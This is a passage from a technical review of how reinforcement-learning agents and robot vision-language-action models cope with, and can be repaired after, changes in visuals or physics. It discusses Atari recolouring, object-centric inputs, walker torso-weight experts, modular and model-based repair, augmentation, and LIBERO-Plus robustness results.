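In Breakout, using similarities lowered the score even before any swap. In Pong, scores varied widely around their averages. They can only range from −21 to 21, yet the standard deviations were 17 to 20, so many results must have been close to a complete win or a complete defeat. Some encoders apparently worked well with their new heads and others hardly at all.

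Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that Atari games require more precision than driving. An agent can correct a small steering error on the next frame, but it loses the point if its paddle arrives slightly late. Their fitted map also did poorly in LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land on a platform. Swaps between a white and a red background scored 8 and 52, compared with about 200 for agents trained as a whole.

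The features in LunarLander matched well by the usual measure, cosine similarity. Across CarRacing and LunarLander, the two methods raised the average similarity between matched images from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99. But two feature vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.98 still differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 20 per cent of that length. At a similarity of 0.92, they differ by 40 per cent. Errors of that size may not matter on a wide road, but they could easily change the agent's action at a critical moment in a landing.

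### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

Another way to find out whether vision is at fault is to do the agent's seeing for it. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, use an object detector to convert each frame into a simpler form before the agent receives it:

- Object masks keep the objects as they look and black out everything else.
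- Binary masks replace each object with a white box.
- Class masks give each type of object its own shade.
- Planes put each type of object on a separate black-and-white layer.
- A semantic vector has no image at all, only a list of the objects' properties, such as position and size.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* compares PPO agents that take these inputs on the altered Atari games. It also includes ScoBots, the inspectable agents that use relations between objects and a decision tree. The table gives scores in the ordinary and altered games.

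| Input | Breakout: paddle and ball red | River Raid: new colours | Pong: opponent stands still | Seaquest: enemies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 391 → 4 | 16,186 → 368 | 18 → −15 | 1,836 → 0 |
| Object masks | 216 → 99 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 18 → 12 | 1,656 → 0 |
| Binary masks | 259 → 256 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 19 → 12 | 732 → 0 |
| Class masks | 222 → 216 | 7,803 → 7,867 | 19 → 3 | 1,832 → 0 |
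| Planes | 371 → 390 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 19 → 17 | 2,013 → 0 |
| Semantic vector | 38 → 38 | 2,175 → 2,175 | 19 → −20 | 293 → 0 |
| ScoBots | 21 → 21 | 2,230 → 2,230 | 16 → 17 | 293 → 0 |

Changing the colours made almost no difference to agents whose input contained no colour, but it cut the Breakout score by more than half when the input was object masks, which keep the colours. This is strong evidence that the pixel-based agent's trouble with the red ball begins with vision. The result depends on the detector still finding the objects after the change, and judging by the scores, it probably did.

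Agents with the simpler inputs scored lower in some games. In ordinary Breakout, the agent with the semantic vector scored a tenth as much as the pixel-based agent. In River Raid, the agents with masks and planes scored about half as much as the pixel-based agent, but they had trained for a fifth as long.

Removing the background can also remove information the agent needs later. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, agents with masks or planes did as well as pixel-based agents in ordinary River Raid, scoring around 8,000 points. In a variant called Linear River, the pixel-based agent still scored 6,689, but the others fell to between 2,705 and 2,932. The masks had hidden the river, so the agents may have learned to infer its course from the positions of other objects, which would stop working when the river changed.

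The results for recolouring agree with the "surgical fine-tuning" experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which retraining the earliest part of an image classifier worked best for corrupted images. But none of the tests above compares a pixel-based Atari agent that keeps its old policy head frozen and retrains its encoder from reward with a fully retrained agent given the same amount of experience.

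In Pong, the agent with the semantic vector received the correct positions but still failed, while the agent with planes kept nearly its full score. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers give more weight to the ball because they process neighbouring parts of the image together, and the ball touches the agent's paddle at each return.

In their own scores against the lazy opponent, the agents with masks and planes rank in a different order, with object masks highest at 20 and planes at 12. In both studies, though, all of these agents did better than the pixel-based agent, and the one with the semantic vector did worst of them. All of them learned Pong from scratch with their new input, so these scores don't show that adding an object detector would repair an existing pixel-based agent.

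In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, none of the inputs helped the agents when the enemies were removed. Every agent in the table scored zero, while the human players' average rose from 2,626 to 12,192, presumably because they could rescue divers without being attacked. The agents had probably learned to earn points by shooting enemies, and a better input does not teach them to pick up divers.

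## What happens when the change is in how the world behaves?

An agent can see its world accurately and still act wrongly if that world starts to behave differently. Suppose someone triples the weight of a walking robot's torso. The camera still shows where every limb is, so the encoder doesn't need to change, but motor commands that suited the lighter body now make the robot fall. In Wibowo and colleagues' scheme, this changes the transitions but not the observation mechanism.

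A change in how the world behaves is hard to confine to one module. Extra weight changes the best command in almost every posture, and by different amounts, whereas a recoloured ball needs much the same correction in every frame. Giving each action its own module, as Chang and colleagues did in their door-opening tasks, would not help much, because the weight affects all the actions. Some researchers therefore leave the old policy as it is and add a correction to its actions. Others give the agent a separate model of how the world works, which it can correct in one place and then use to work out new actions in every situation.

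### A correction for a heavier walker

An experiment from April 2026 tested an added correction on an agent that works from images. In walker-walk, a standard simulation, a two-legged robot earns up to 1,000 points per episode for staying upright and walking forward. The controller receives the last three colour frames. It learned to walk with a torso of normal weight, and its score fell to about 26 when the researchers made the torso three or five times heavier.

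The researchers kept this controller fixed and built a repair system around it:

1. A second encoder, also frozen, turns recent images into features, which the program compresses to 64 numbers. This encoder is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns by predicting the features of one part of its input from another part.
2. The program compares the 64 numbers with the averages for the ordinary torso and for each heavier torso.
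3. If the numbers are close enough to the ordinary average, the controller acts alone.
4. Otherwise, a small network trained for the closest heavier torso adds its correction to the controller's action.

The researchers call these small networks experts. Each one learned from pairs of examples in which one example was better than the other. An earlier version with the same design but less informative pairs did not help, and its effects on the heavier torsos ranged from −2.09 to +0.25 points.

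The table shows how the experts changed the average return over 30 matched episodes. The last column shows results from a repeat of the test with the same experts on 30 new episodes. The last two rows come from separate tests, in which the researchers trained a new expert for each change.

| Condition | Controller alone | With experts | With experts, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary torso | not in the main results | +4.68 | −3.64 |
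| Torso 3 times heavier | 26.4 | +5.25 | +6.91 |
| Torso 5 times heavier | 26.8 | +5.95 | +8.08 |
| Gravity 5 times stronger | 21.3 | +2.61 | – |
| Motor gear ratio scaled to 0.3 | 65.2 | −17.05 | – |

The controller scored 975.5 with joint damping doubled and 934.9 with altered friction, so its return on the ordinary walker is probably above 900 as well. The heavier torsos therefore lowered its return by around 900 points. The experts recovered less than 1 per cent of that, leaving a score of 32 out of 1,000, which means the walker is still not walking. Even without that estimate, the ordinary return must be at least 409.9, because one of the alternative methods lowered it by that much, so the experts recovered at most about 2 per cent of the loss. The researchers at one point describe a return of about 90 as close to ordinary performance, which doesn't fit these figures.

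The gains are small but unlikely to be chance. In the first test, their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 2.1 to 8.6 points for the lighter of the two heavy torsos and from 2.8 to 9.1 for the heavier. But all the walker episodes test a single controller, trained from one random seed, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. The researchers also didn't train a new controller on the heavier walker for comparison. With a torso five times heavier, the motors may be too weak for normal walking, in which case much of the loss was unrecoverable.

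The experiment is better evidence about protecting old skills than about restoring lost ones. With the experts in place, the return on the ordinary walker didn't change significantly. Fine-tuning the whole controller lowered it by 20.1 points in the first test and 49.7 in the second, or roughly 2 and 5 per cent. A single correction with nothing to switch it off lowered it by 409.9, and a coarse switch reduced that loss to 40.1, so most of the benefit on the ordinary walker came from switching the correction off when it wasn't needed.

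It is less clear that the agent needs a matching expert for each torso. The researchers report that choosing an expert at random also did surprisingly well in the changed conditions. They object mainly that this method lacks a principled rule. Perhaps the experts had learned much the same correction.

The gear-ratio test failed outright, although with a p-value of 0.07 the size of the drop is uncertain. The controller failed in nearly the same way every time with the heavier torsos, but with the altered gears some episodes scored about 15 and others about 90. The difference between a better and a worse example was therefore often due to luck, and the expert learned from those differences. The problem did not show up in training, where the expert picked the better example in 78 per cent of pairs, compared with 66 per cent for the experts that helped with the heavier torsos.

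The researchers repeated the test on cheetah-run, where a simulated animal runs on two legs. With a torso five times heavier, the experts added 10.8 points in the first test and 5.3 in the second. With a torso three times heavier, the gains of 2.4 and 1.1 were not significant, and the encoder had trouble distinguishing this body from the ordinary one.

### Something has changed, but what?

The repair system is excellent at detecting when a stretch of images shows unusual conditions, but poor at choosing which expert fits them.

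The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual example gets a higher "unusual" score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Simple statistical detectors reached at least 0.99 on both tasks when telling ordinary torsos from heavier ones. With a threshold that produced false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary examples, they caught more than 95 per cent of the examples at every heavier weight, including three weights that the researchers had not used to set up the detectors.

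The researchers then tried to distinguish torsos that already had an expert (3 and 5 times heavier) from new ones (4, 6 and 8 times heavier). Eight methods scored between 0.48 and 0.67, close to guessing. Since such different methods all failed, the problem is probably in the encoder's features. For the walker, examples from one heavy torso were spread over a distance up to 8.1 times the gap between the averages for two heavy torsos.

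That test is harsh in one way, because a single expert might work for torsos both 4 and 5 times heavier, and then confusing the two would do no harm. Mistaking one kind of fault for another is a bigger problem. When the researchers ran the torso experts on a walker with altered gears and a normal torso, the program classified 54 per cent of the examples as having a torso three times heavier. On average, this walker's features were almost equally far from those of the ordinary walker and those of the walker with the heavier torso.

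Images make this kind of diagnosis difficult because different faults can look alike. If a walker's torso sits low in the picture, it may be too heavy, its motors may be too weak, or the camera may have tilted upwards. The agent would need a new encoder if the camera had tilted, but new motor commands for either of the other faults. It could detect a tilted camera from the position of the ground, but it might have to try several movements to tell extra weight from weak motors.

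A detector that can't identify the fault can still keep the system from interfering with a working controller. A walker with altered friction had hardly any trouble walking, but when the system had no option to reject all the experts, it applied them constantly and lowered the walker's performance by 23.2 points. With that option, it used an expert on 1.1 per cent of examples, and the loss fell to 8.1 points. With doubled damping, the option reduced the loss from 18.0 points to 2.7.

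Detecting a change, though, doesn't show which part of the agent to repair. Retraining the wrong part can leave performance low, as it did in the image-classifier tests by Lee and colleagues. An agent that detects only that something is wrong has to try the modules one by one, retrain everything, or find a way to make the repair without a diagnosis. The walker's designers avoided this choice by deciding in advance which changes would occur and training an expert for each.

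### Repair the model, then plan again

A model-based agent learns to predict what will happen next and what reward it will bring, then uses those predictions to choose actions or train its policy. When the world changes, the predictions are an obvious place to make repairs. If the agent corrects a prediction that has become wrong, planning can adjust the rest of its behaviour accordingly.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) uses a test designed to separate these two steps. The agent can reach either of two goals, one worth 4 points and the other 2. After it learns to head for the 4-point goal, the researchers cut that goal's reward to 1 point. They then keep the agent inside a small area around that goal during training, but test it from starting points all over the map.

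A small change in the rewards thus reverses the best route from most places. With a discount factor of 0.99, at a point 10 steps from the first goal and 20 steps from the second, the first goal is initially worth about 4 × 0.99¹⁰ = 3.6 and the second about 2 × 0.99²⁰ = 1.6, so the agent should go to the first. After the change, the first is worth only 0.9, so the agent should go to the second, even though it has had no new experience near that goal.

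Ordinary model-based agents fail this test, including PlaNet and Dreamer, two well-known designs that learn from images. They learn from a store of past experience, and they fail whatever its size. A large store still contains old visits to the first goal that earned 4 points, which contradict the new visits. A small store soon fills with new visits and loses the old visits to the second goal, so the agent forgets that the second goal is worth 2 points.

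Alver and colleagues divide both the store and the model by region. The agent uses its early exploration to group situations with similar rewards. In every run it found three groups, one for each goal and one for everywhere else. When a reward doesn't fit what it has seen before, the agent finds the situation's group, deletes that group's old experience and updates only that group's model. It then retrains its action values with the predictions of all the models.

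The simplest version keeps three complete models and takes three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. Another version uses one shared network and gives each region its own reward head, the part that predicts the reward. After the change, the agent retrains one head and freezes the rest of the model. This version takes about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent.

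Both versions adapted in a driving task and a small grid world. The researchers also tested the version that needs less computation with PlaNet and Dreamer on a simulated arm, which the agent sees as a 64 × 64 image. After the change, agents with divided models came close to the best possible return, and they did so much faster than agents with an undivided model and a store that deletes old experience similar to the new.

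This local repair succeeded in an agent that works from images, but it mainly repaired the agent's knowledge of rewards. In one variant, the ground around the first goal also becomes slippery, so that the agent slips 20 per cent of the time, and the results followed the same pattern. But the version that retrains only a reward head must have succeeded there without learning about the slipping. Its alarm also depends on unfamiliar rewards, so a heavier torso that led to familiar low rewards might not set it off.

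Maity, Modak and Toso (2026), in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, also study changes in the transitions, in worlds small enough to list in a table. For each state and action, the table gives the reward and the probability of each next state. The agent knows when a change may have occurred but not which entries it affected.

For each entry, the agent decides how much past data to use. It starts with data from the current period and adds earlier periods one at a time, each time calculating a range of plausible values. It stops when no value fits all the ranges. Suppose current data put an average reward between 0.2 and 0.6, and adding the previous period narrows this to between 0.3 and 0.5. If adding another period gives a range of 0 to 0.2, no value fits all three ranges, so the agent uses only the current and previous periods. After doing this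 for every entry, the agent calculates the best policy for the whole table.

The agent never has to identify the cause of a change. Maity and colleagues compared their method, which uses separate histories, with one that used the same length of history for the whole table. They ran simulations with 50 states and four actions, in which one to four reward entries and the same number of transition rows changed at a time. Over the last 40 periods, their method reduced the shortfall from the best possible return by 65.2 per cent when one of each changed and by 28.2 per cent when four of each did. They also prove that if the share of entries that change is small enough, the long-run shortfall grows no faster than the square root of that share, ignoring logarithmic factors.

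These results assume that the agent sees the true state and that its data come from independent samples of every state and action, instead of from the path it happens to take. Robots rarely meet these conditions. A more basic problem is that whether a change counts as small depends on how the agent represents its world. A heavier torso changes a single number in a physics simulator, but it would change nearly every row in a table of transitions.

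### Separate factors for separate changes

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn a description in which a change in how the world behaves alters only a few numbers. Their method, FANS-RL, extends AdaRL by letting these numbers, called change factors, vary over time and even within an episode.

In a good description, one factor could represent the torso's weight and influence the predicted movement of every joint. The policy receives the relevant factors as extra inputs, as in AdaRL. A policy trained on different torso weights can then adjust when the agent's estimate of the weight changes, without any change to its network.

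This comes closer to the diagnosis that the walker's encoder could not provide. Feng and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about cause and effect, an agent with enough data can identify which parts of the state a change affects and whether the reward has changed. The agent must observe the state, but not the factors themselves. The guarantee doesn't hold for images, because the features an encoder learns may not correspond to the real variables.

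In most of the tests, the agent received measurements instead of images. These tests included a running robot in changing wind and gravity and a four-legged robot whose mass changed. FANS-RL earned significantly higher returns than earlier methods that described all the changes with one shared set of numbers. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the separate factors hurt performance the most. On the running robot, FANS-RL's advantage over the earlier methods also grew as conditions changed faster.

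In the test with images, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a target. FANS-RL's best average return was 18.01, against 12.45 for the next-best method, whose score came from an earlier paper. Only the target's position varied between episodes, which Feng and colleagues count as a change in reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can detect a heavier arm from camera images.

FANS-RL agents also train while conditions are changing, so their policies get practice with different values of the factors. The walker's controller had trained with only one torso weight and had never learned to adjust for a different one, so even a correct estimate of the new weight would have helped it little.

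### Trying the modules until one works

An agent with a stock of ready-made modules can search for the right one by trial and error. Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton (2022), in *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition*, built a grid world to study this. Each of its 64 tasks combines one of four kinds of obstacle or object, one of four target colours and one of four sets of controls, which determine what each command does. Under one set, for example, the command to turn left moves the agent forward.

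The agent has four modules for each of these three aspects and makes a policy by chaining together one module for each aspect. New controls change how the world behaves, and swapping the last module should be enough to handle them. This worked when the researchers told the agent which modules to use. After training on some of the tasks, it performed well on combinations it had never practised, with no further training.

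An agent that isn't told which modules to use tries every combination in the new task and keeps the one that earns the most reward. With four modules for each of three aspects, that means 4³ = 64 trials, and with six aspects it would mean 4,096. If the agent knew that only one of the three aspects had changed, it would need to test only nine combinations, because there are three possible replacements for each aspect. Mendez and colleagues did not test this shortcut.

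After the search, the agent practises with copies of the chosen modules, so early mistakes can't damage the originals. It then updates the shared modules using stored experience from earlier tasks as well as the new one. In the grid world, it learned new tasks faster than agents trained separately on each, without forgetting the old ones. It had 86,350 adjustable parameters, compared with 1,080,320 across the 64 separate agents.

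The results were weaker on 48 simulated robot-arm tasks, which combined four makes of arm with four objects and three arrangements of obstacles. The modular agents again learned fastest. But the researchers had to alter the training method, and because of this the combined modules often didn't work until they had further training. Updating the shared modules also lowered performance on tasks the agent had just learned, and later training recovered only part of the loss.

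In a plain chain of modules, the first must pass on everything the later ones need, so any change to it affects them all. Mendez and colleagues avoided this by giving each module only the part of the state that concerned its own job. A designer can divide a list of measurements this way, but a raw camera image mixes the arm, the object and the obstacle together. Searching the stock of modules also helps only if it already contains a suitable one. Four modules for four familiar arms may not include one that can control an arm with a worn joint.

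In *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021) let the network choose its own modules from moment to moment. Their agent has five modules, and an attention mechanism activates the three most relevant to the current image and instruction. The active modules learn from short stretches of experience, while the attention mechanisms learn from stretches four times as long. This is meant to let the modules adapt quickly to new details while the rules for choosing and connecting them stay fairly stable.

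The researchers trained agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, then tested them in larger rooms without further training. In the hardest rooms, the two-speed modular agent succeeded 47 per cent of the time, an ordinary recurrent network 19 per cent, and the same modular network trained at one speed 2 per cent. Modules therefore didn't help here without a suitable training method. In a separate test, the two-speed method worked less well when attention learned quickly and the modules slowly, instead of the reverse.

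Larger rooms make the task longer but don't change how anything in it behaves, so this is only indirect evidence about repair. The modules also specialized by situation, which wouldn't suit a change in physics. In a memory task, one module was always active when the agent was about to reach the goal and another when it neared a junction. If a walking robot's modules were divided the same way, a heavier torso would affect the robot in every situation, so every module would have to change.

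### Letting the healthy parts outvote the faulty one

An agent can sometimes repair itself without finding the fault, if some of its parts don't depend on whatever has failed. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a system for simulated robots. It consists of several networks that all learn the same task, each from a different random selection of the robot's sensors. If each of five networks has a 50 per cent chance of using a given sensor, the chance that all five depend on it is about 3 per cent.

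Each network proposes an action μ and a variance σ², which is larger when the network is less certain. The system combines the proposals one after another. When it adds network n, it moves the running average towards that network's proposal by the fraction

k = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σₙ²),

where σ̄² is the variance of the combination so far. Suppose one network proposes 0.2 with variance 0.01, and another, confused by a faulty sensor, proposes 0.8 with variance 0.09. Then k = 0.1 and the combined action is 0.26, close to the first network's proposal.

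The system then treats the combined action as the correct answer and trains every network towards it, with more weight on the uncertain ones. In this example, the more uncertain network gets a weight of 0.97 and the other 0.59. It trains after every step, while the robot is moving, without rewards or a human expert.

Lemmel and colleagues tested it on a four-legged robot by adding a constant error of 0.1 to the reading for one leg's angle. Without further learning, the robot could no longer move forward. Over 100 episodes of self-training, groups in which each network received readings from 50 or 70 per cent of the sensors recovered nearly all their original performance. A group whose networks all received readings from every sensor did not recover. When the researchers instead fixed another leg sensor's reading at zero, the group recovered only partly. The tests used three random seeds,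 and the inputs were simple lists of measurements.

A faulty sensor changes only what the robot observes, so its old way of walking is still right and some of the networks can still produce it. If the torso became heavier, every network would have learned to walk with a lighter one. They might all choose the same action, even with high confidence, but training them towards that action would only reinforce the mistake.

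## Can broader training or continual learning make local repair unnecessary?

Broader training already makes local repair unnecessary for some changes. *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports that π0.5, a large model that controls robot arms, succeeds in about 95 per cent of tests with a new background and 97 per cent with new lighting. It succeeds in only 75 per cent when the camera moves, and many other models do far worse. An agent that keeps learning after deployment could in principle adapt to changes that nobody foresaw, but it will perform badly until it adapts, and it may lose old skills as it learns new ones.

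### Training on more varied pictures and worlds

Image augmentation changes the training images and leaves the world alone. A program might shift each image by a few pixels, pass it through a filter with random weights, or blend it with an unrelated photograph:

õ = (1 − α)o + αm

Here o is the agent's image, m is the photograph and α sets the strength of the blend. With α = 0.5, each pixel is the average of the corresponding pixels in the two images. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses random filters and blended photographs equally often.

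Domain randomisation changes the simulator instead. Besides textures, lighting and camera positions, it can vary friction or the weight of a robot's limbs, which editing the image can't imitate. A third method, used in the Procgen games, generates new levels automatically so that the agent can't rely on one layout.

Training on varied levels helps because it breaks misleading correlations. Suppose an agent computes its action as w₁f + w₂g. If f and g both equal the right action in one level, the agent can use either. Adding a level where f is still right but g has the opposite sign leaves only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the agent has to stop using g.

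But varied training only stops an agent from relying on cues that vary, and it may not help outside the range covered in training. Training on three colours of grass was not enough for Ricciardi and colleagues' car, and 50 generated mazes were not enough for Ghosh and colleagues' PPO agent.

Performance can drop sharply just outside the training range. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to move objects with a simulated arm while they rotated the camera by 0 to 20 degrees. Within that range, π0.5 succeeded about 71 per cent of the time. It succeeded 28 per cent of the time at 24 degrees and 21 per cent at 28 degrees.

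Variety in training also doesn't indicate which changes an agent should ignore. Peng and colleagues therefore made two altered versions of each training image, one with a different background and no distracting objects, and one with the target object moved. They added two terms to PPO's loss. One penalises the agent if its action probabilities differ between the original and the version with the new background, and the other rewards a difference, up to a limit, between the original and the version with the moved target.

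This raised π0.5's average success rate from 46 to 63 per cent across new textures, lighting, object poses and clutter. The rate for OpenVLA, another large robot model, rose from 78 to 87 per cent. Performance under new lighting improved even though the paired images never varied the lighting. However, the simulator supplied the exact outline of every object, which a real camera can't do.

### Borrowing an encoder trained on photographs

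An agent's own training images may never be varied enough, but collections of photographs contain almost every colour and texture. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIE-G, a method that trains a policy on features from a frozen network that has already learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

PIE-G was tested on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which simulated robots train in an ordinary scene and then face new colours or a background video. The hard version of the video test also hides the ground. The table compares PIE-G with DrQ-v2, whose only augmentation is a slight shift of the training images, and SVEA, which uses stronger augmentation. The maximum score is 1,000.

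| Task and change | DrQ-v2 | SVEA | PIE-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking: new colours | 168 | 760 | 884 |
| Walking: easy video | 175 | 819 | 871 |
| Walking: hard video | 34 | 377 | 600 |
| Swinging up a pole: new colours | 277 | 837 | 749 |
| Swinging up a pole: hard video | 130 | 393 | 401 |
| Running: hard video | 23 | 105 | 154 |

Strong augmentation accounts for most of the improvement with new colours. The encoder makes more difference with the hard videos, where PIE-G beat the best earlier method by an average of 55 per cent over six tasks. PIE-G also used strong augmentation, so its results reflect the combined effect of the encoder and augmentation.

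Augmentation can lower performance in the original setting. In a robot-arm task, SVEA scored 49 in the training colours, while DrQ-v2 scored 204 and PIE-G 199. In a drawer-closing task in the original scene, SVEA succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the other two at least 98 per cent.

PIE-G's encoder still changes slightly in a new scene, because it keeps recalculating the average and spread of the features. Yuan and colleagues found that this improved PIE-G's scores with the hardest backgrounds. It amounts to a very small local repair that needs no reward.

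Another approach, masked pre-training, hides parts of an image and trains the encoder to fill them in. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a 2022 version called MVP beat encoders trained on labelled images. But *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (Arnold and Sha, 2023) notes that MVP struggled to beat an agent that received only measurements of the robot's body.

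Zhang and colleagues' own encoder, APE, learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph and different features to other photographs. After each round of training, the program uses the hardest alterations more often, in proportion to

exp(α(1 − accuracy)).

With α = 1 and accuracies of 90, 70 and 50 per cent on three sets of alterations, their shares in the next round would be 27, 33 and 40 per cent. The first three layers then stay frozen while the last layer learns along with the agent.

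APE sped up learning in both DrQ-v2 and DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its world. But the tests used unchanged environments, so they don't show that the agents would cope better with a new colour or camera position.

### When should the encoder stay frozen?

On hard video backgrounds, PIE-G's walker scored 600 with a frozen encoder and 455 when the encoder kept training. Fine-tuning on one scene can evidently undo some of the generality the encoder gained from photographs.

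Arnold and Sha found the opposite in a simple game where a block has to jump over an obstacle. They trained an encoder on 70 obstacle positions, then froze it and trained a new policy on 70 other positions. The agent learned worse than one trained from scratch, though fine-tuning the encoder solved the problem.

The frozen encoder's features contained all the information needed to choose the right action, but they were arranged in a way that made the policy hard to learn. The best policy is to jump when the obstacle is exactly 14 pixels away, and a linear calculation could predict the right action from the frozen features every time. Among each image's five nearest neighbours in the frozen features, 91 per cent had the same correct action as the image, compared with 99 per cent after fine-tuning.

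This also matters for local repair, because an encoder can give a new policy head all the information it needs and still make the head slow to learn.

Arnold and Sha's results also depended on the task. Freezing an encoder trained on photographs worked well for navigating realistic rooms, and fine-tuning it brought no clear gain. In general, they recommend freezing the early layers, which detect patterns useful in many tasks, and adapting the later ones. This approach suits a new task with familiar-looking images. For corrupted images, Lee and colleagues had more success retraining the first block, so the best layers to retrain depend on what has changed.

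### Large robot models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) such as OpenVLA and π0.5 start from networks trained on images and text from the internet. They then learn from recordings of robots to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Many succeed in more than 90 per cent of tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters these tasks in seven ways to make 10,030 new ones. The table shows success rates for six of these kinds of change, leaving out reworded instructions. The figures for π0.5 and LingBot-VA come from *Faster-WAM*, and the rest come from *LIBERO-Plus*.

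| Model | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1% | 4% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 29% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56% | 32% | 89% | 93% | 76% | 74% |
| RIPT-VLA | 55% | 31% | 88% | 92% | 74% | 74% |
| π0 | 14% | 6% | 85% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| π0.5 | 75% | 78% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| LingBot-VA | 41% | 83% | 82% | 53% | 64% | 76% |

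Some of these changes are large. Some camera tests double the distance to the scene or move the camera tens of degrees around it, while others turn the camera by only 2 degrees.

Large-scale training helps most when the camera moves. In *TBD-VLA* (2026), it raised success by 58 percentage points in that case and by 28 points with noisy images. A second camera, mounted on the robot's wrist, also helps. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded in only 10 per cent of the tests in which the camera moved.

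More varied demonstrations can almost solve the camera problem. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations that included the same general kinds of change as the test. Its success rate rose from 56 to 93 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 22 to 30 per cent with a new starting pose. They also found that two changes together did more harm than expected from their separate effects, so training on each change separately may not be enough.

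Moving the camera or the arm may be harder to handle because it changes how a position in the image relates to the required movement. Most models give commands in fixed coordinates, so the same grasp can require different commands when the robot's starting pose changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead describes movements in coordinates that depend on what the model observes. Its method succeeded in 70 per cent of camera tests and 66 per cent of starting-pose tests.

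Dividing the model into modules doesn't solve this by itself. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates a planner, which interprets the instruction, from an "action expert" that moves the arm. New lighting, backgrounds and noise each lowered the model's success rate by less than 2 percentage points, but moving the camera lowered it from 89 to 10 per cent.

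### Models that predict what they will see

*VLANeXt Family* (2026) explains that world action models replace the image-and-text network with one that has learned to generate video. They learn to predict future images and robot actions together. The table entries for LingBot-VA, one of these models, show that predicting video doesn't guarantee robustness to a new background.

*ResWAM* (2026) gives a plausible reason. A model that predicts every pixel of the next frame must represent the background in detail, so a new background can disturb the features it acts on. Fast-WAM, which predicts whole frames, succeeded in 54 per cent of background tests and 38 per cent of noise tests. *ResWAM*, which predicts only changes in the features of a pretrained vision network, succeeded in 98 and 86 per cent of the same tests, respectively. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026)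 also found that features from general-purpose vision networks improved robustness.

Another model, *ΔWAM* (2026), has an overall success rate of 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, slightly above π0.5, but only 61 per cent with a moved camera and 58 per cent with a changed layout. These models learn mainly from demonstrations, so their results may not apply to agents such as DreamerV3 that learn from reward.

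### Reaching for where the object used to be

A model can look robust to new backgrounds because it has memorised where to move. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped nothing. When objects were moved by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4 units.

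This is another shortcut. The objects had hardly moved between demonstrations, so their usual position was as good a cue as the image. *RageVLA* (2026) removes this shortcut by placing every object at a random position and angle during training. This variety was more useful here than model size. RageVLA has only 0.21 billion parameters and trained on none of the test layouts, but its performance declines far more slowly than π0.5's as objects move farther.

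In *HarnessPAI* (2026), extra demonstrations raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-PRO from 35 to 74 per cent. These demonstrations came from the same 60 altered tasks as the test, with different random starting conditions. This is closer to retraining after a change than to preparing for an unknown one.

### Does learning from reward help?

Most VLAs learn by imitation, but some then train further with reinforcement learning. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a task where OpenVLA had to pick up an object and put it in a container. Both versions trained with 16 table surfaces and 16 objects.

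PPO did about as well as imitation when only the image changed. It did better with unfamiliar objects and containers, and much better when objects or the arm started in new positions, or when an object moved during the task. Through trial and error, the arm had reached many positions missing from the demonstrations and learned to recover from failed grasps. But practising on the same tables doesn't show the agent any new ones, which may be why it did no better when the image changed.

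Imitation learning stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, or roughly 315,000 steps. On unseen objects and tables, PPO overtook it after about 400,000 steps and finished 43 per cent ahead. These amounts of data are similar, but the demonstrations have to come from a person or program that can already do the task, and PPO requires a place where the robot can fail safely.

The LIBERO-Plus results agree with this. RIPT-VLA, which also learned from reward, did no better with changed images than OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation.

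Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, found a larger benefit, with PPO raising π0.5's average success over five kinds of visual change from 57 to 74 per cent. It also raised success on the ordinary tasks from 79 to 93 per cent, so much of the gain probably came from doing the task better in general. The imitation-trained π0.5 in the table averages 88 per cent over the same kinds of change, though it trained on more tasks.

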